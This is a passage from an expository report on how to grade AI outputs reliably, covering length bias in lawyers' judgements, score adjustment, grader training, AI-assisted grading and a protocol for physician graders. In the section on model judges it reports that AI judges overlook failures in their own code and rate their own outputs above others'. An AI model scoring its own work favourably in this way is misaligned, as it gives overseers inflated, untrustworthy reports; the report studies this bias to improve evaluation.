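A rubric directs graders' attention to named criteria, which should limit the halo effect, whereas in a paired choice graders only pick the better answer. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using 51 practising lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven volunteered through the pro bono programmes of the two large American firms where they worked, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company.

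The lawyers graded AI work on 30 realistic tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or preparing questions for jurors. Such work has no answer key, so Yang and colleagues deliberately varied its quality by telling Claude Opus 4.6 to be excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. On each task, a lawyer either scored three outputs, one from each level, with an expert-written rubric or compared the same three in pairs.

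| | Rubric | Paired choice |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements collected | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |
| Comparisons that favoured the output meant to be better | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.15 | 0.91 |

Paired choices recovered the intended order much better than rubric grading and took less than half the time. Part of the difference may come from the rubrics, since about three-quarters of comparisons on individual criteria were ties. But the output meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so a lawyer who always chose the longer document would have matched the intended order more often than any real grader did. The correlation of 0.91 doesn't rule out a length bias, because it comes from pooling many lawyers' choices, and pooling doesn't remove a preference they share.

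Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent output stayed the same, but Claude wrote a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent one by as much as the original had been shorter. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helps an output when it is longer exactly as much as it hurts when it is shorter, then

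win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

where L is the part associated with length and Q is everything else. This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0. Length accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. With only 12 lawyers, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 44% to 94%.

Not all of this 66% is necessarily bias. The instructions for an excellent output called for depth and completeness, which take words. If the excellent memo had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the longer version of the weaker memo had about 3,000, and some of the added analysis was probably useful, so the lawyers may have been responding partly to a real improvement. But in the original comparisons, they chose the output meant to be better 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. If they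 were rewarding the extra content, a larger difference should have mattered more. This makes it somewhat more likely that they used length as a shortcut for judging quality, though it doesn't settle the question.

### Adjusting scores for length and style

A developer can also leave the grading alone and adjust the results afterwards. The usual method is a logistic regression. In the version that *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, the log odds that graders prefer model A's answer to model B's have three parts:

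log odds = difference in ability + φ × tanh(difference in length) + adjustment for the difficulty of the request

The function tanh levels off, so going from 100 extra words to 200 counts for more than going from 1,100 to 1,200. After estimating φ from all the comparisons, the developer sets the length term to zero and calculates how often A would win if the answers were equally long. Suppose A wins 60% of the time, a log odds of 0.41, and the length term averages 0.30. The adjusted log odds are 0.11, and A's win rate falls to 53%. The same approach works for other features, such as the number of headings or bullet points, and requires no new grading. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) explains that the benchmark Arena-Hard-v2, for instance, reuses the same pairwise judgements.

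The regression doesn't show why longer answers win. If half of the 0.30 in the example comes from useful content, the right figure is 56%, and the adjustment has removed credit for real quality. In Lin's *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), AI judges graded exam answers, and the longer ones seem to have scored higher because they covered more. Length and score had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 within a question, but Lin found no premium for length when comparing writers. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), by contrast, the preferred clinical answers were longer but tended to score lower on safety-critical criteria.

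A better regression includes a separate count of the correct and necessary points in each answer, so that the length term captures only what the points do not explain. This fails when length and quality almost always rise together, as in the original JudgmentBench comparisons. Developers should at least report the raw and adjusted results.

Another option is to make the answers equally long before anyone judges them. Zarei and colleagues gave each summary a budget of 10% of its article's length and had the model rewrite any that missed it. The longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons before this change and 57% after it. But the graders then judge answers that users would never see, and a model that needs extra words to make its answers safe loses those words.

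### Writing out the reasoning, and training

People can also be less influenced by wording when they have to lay out a problem before deciding. In a 1999 experiment described by Berthet, Gerard Hodgkinson and colleagues tested this on the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses. Management students read about a company facing a major decision. When the text emphasised gains, 45.5% chose the cautious option, compared with 9% when it emphasised losses. Other students first drew a causal map, a diagram of how they thought the factors in the decision affected one another. Among them, 36.4% chose the cautious option under either wording. Senior managers at a bank showed the same pattern.

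The percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, so the groups may have been small, and a modest framing effect could have gone undetected after the mapping. A causal map might also do little for someone who doesn't know enough to draw a good one. The nearest equivalent for graders is to list an answer's main claims, and what would follow if each were false, before giving a verdict. This should help with framing and first impressions, though that is an inference from results on a business decision. It also takes more time, which raises the cost when an expert charges by the hour.

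Another approach is to change graders' habits through training. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported that a single session with an educational video or computer game reduced several biases, including anchoring, and that some of the benefit remained two to three months later. But the participants were tested on the kinds of problem they had trained on, so it is much less certain that the benefit would carry over to physicians reading AI answers. The Pakistani physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when some of the AI's recommendations contained errors. It would be prudent to repeat any training every few months and measure its effect with known-answer items.

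### Giving graders AI help

An AI assistant can look up sources or criticise an answer faster than a person can, which should help graders who lack knowledge or time. But graders can adopt its mistakes. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of AI assistance with no assistance, using claims on which their fact-checking model had low confidence. The best form showed only search results and quotations from the sources. When the model's verdict was right, raters who saw these were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters.

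Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the model was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong. A debate, in which the assistant argued for both verdicts, avoided this harm but didn't improve accuracy. In the later round, when the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and showing verdicts with the model's confidence reduced it. Assistance that helps beginners may therefore not help experts, or may even make them less accurate.

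*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem on a larger scale, using 35,613 judgements from 416 crowdworkers on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. One of the study's two assistants offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. The other split the task into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high.

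| Majority of three raters correct | No help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers: all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Three possible answers: questions the model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Task split into parts: all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Task split into parts: questions the model got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Errors that had varied between people became more of a shared bias. The comparison was not randomised, and Shi and colleagues chose tasks that models often get wrong, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

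Experts still miss an AI's errors, but better-designed assistance can help. In *EduPanel*, experts who checked an AI judge's output caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct output. They also revised only about a fifth of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, so noticing an error doesn't always lead to changing a score. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studied people who report illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, their odds of choosing the correct legal provision were about 11 times as high with "evaluative" assistance, which helps people weigh the options, as with a conventional explanation of the AI's answer. The interval is wide, from about 4 to 28, but even the lower end is a large effect.

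Automated critics also sometimes invent faults. Jain and colleagues cite work on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for faults in AI answers, which found a trade-off between catching more real faults and inventing fewer false ones. A grader who receives a list of ten faults, two of them imaginary, has to check all ten. This suggests having the assistant provide passages from sources that the grader can read, and showing her its verdict only after she has given her own.

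### Replacing people with model judges

Model judges don't remove bias, although they are cheap, don't get tired and can repeat a judgement thousands of times. They are sensitive to length and position, and many overrate their own outputs. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether outputs met yes-or-no criteria, some of which a computer could check. Most models were more likely to overlook a failure in their own code than in code from unrelated models. GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to, but this is a ratio between small error rates, since its verdicts on code were 97% accurate overall. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote among judges from different companies reduced self-preference on criteria a computer could check,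 but did not eliminate it.

Self-preference varies between models. In Wang and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored themselves more than 0.7 points above the other judges' average on a 10-point scale, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored themselves about 0.3 points below it. All these models have newer successors, so these figures are out of date. The judges' scores were on average 0.46 points higher than those of 26 payments industry experts. Self-preference can also exaggerate a real advantage. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), three researchers rated the feedback that OpenAI's o1 gave programming students higher on average than feedback from teaching assistants, and o1 rated its own feedback higher still.

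Lin found no self-preference when judges had a rubric. This may be because most of the exam questions came with an official answer, whereas a model judging code has to work out whether the code is right. Removing the detailed criteria from the rubric made no measurable difference to reliability. Removing the official answer as well reduced reliability from 0.89 to 0.63 and raised scores by 7% of full marks. The test covered only 24 questions and two model families, and had no human graders. Still, it suggests that model judges are more useful when experts have already written down the answer than when grading still requires expert judgement.

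### A protocol for physicians grading medical answers

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model answers patients' questions better than the old one. Five physicians are available to grade both models' answers to 200 questions. The steps below combine the remedies.

| Step | What it is meant to reduce |
|---|---|
| 1. Before grading, other physicians list the points each answer must contain and the errors that would be dangerous. They also settle disputed standards, such as whether an answer needs a disclaimer | Disagreement about standards that would later look like error |
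| 2. A coordinator hides which model wrote each answer, gives all the answers the same layout and randomises the order separately for each grader | Source labels, formatting, position and sequence effects |
| 3. The grader reads the question and notes the likely problem, its urgency and what she would advise | Anchoring on the AI's answer |
| 4. She checks every dose and opens the sources behind the claims that matter most. A search tool may show her passages but no verdict | Confident wording, impressive citations and automation bias |
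| 5. For each answer, she first records any dangerous error, then which listed points it covers. Only then does she choose the better answer or call them equal | Halo effect and forced choices between equal answers |
| 6. The developer mixes in known-answer items and tells graders their false positive rates for polished and plain answers | Surface features and overconfidence |
| 7. The analyst reports results with and without an adjustment for length, using the count of covered points | Length that adds nothing |
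| 8. A model judge from another company reads the answers separately. Where it reports a danger that the graders missed, a new physician reads the answer before seeing the model's reason | Errors that the panel shares |

If three physicians grade each pair and each spends 10 minutes on it, the main grading takes 100 hours. For step 6, each of the five physicians could judge 40 extra pairs that each contain one answer with a known error. That answer would be polished in half of the pairs and plain in the other half. This adds about 33 hours and gives the developer the 100 wrong answers of each kind needed to detect a 10-point difference in the panel's false positive rates. The physicians should earn the same hourly rate for careful checking whichever model wins.

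Some steps may create new problems. A physician who has written her own advice first might give a low grade to a sound answer that differs from it, which is why step 1 lists the acceptable points in advance. The developer can test a time-consuming step by using it on a random half of the known-answer items and comparing error rates between the halves. If writing advice first takes two minutes per pair and leaves error rates unchanged, the graders could spend that time opening another source.
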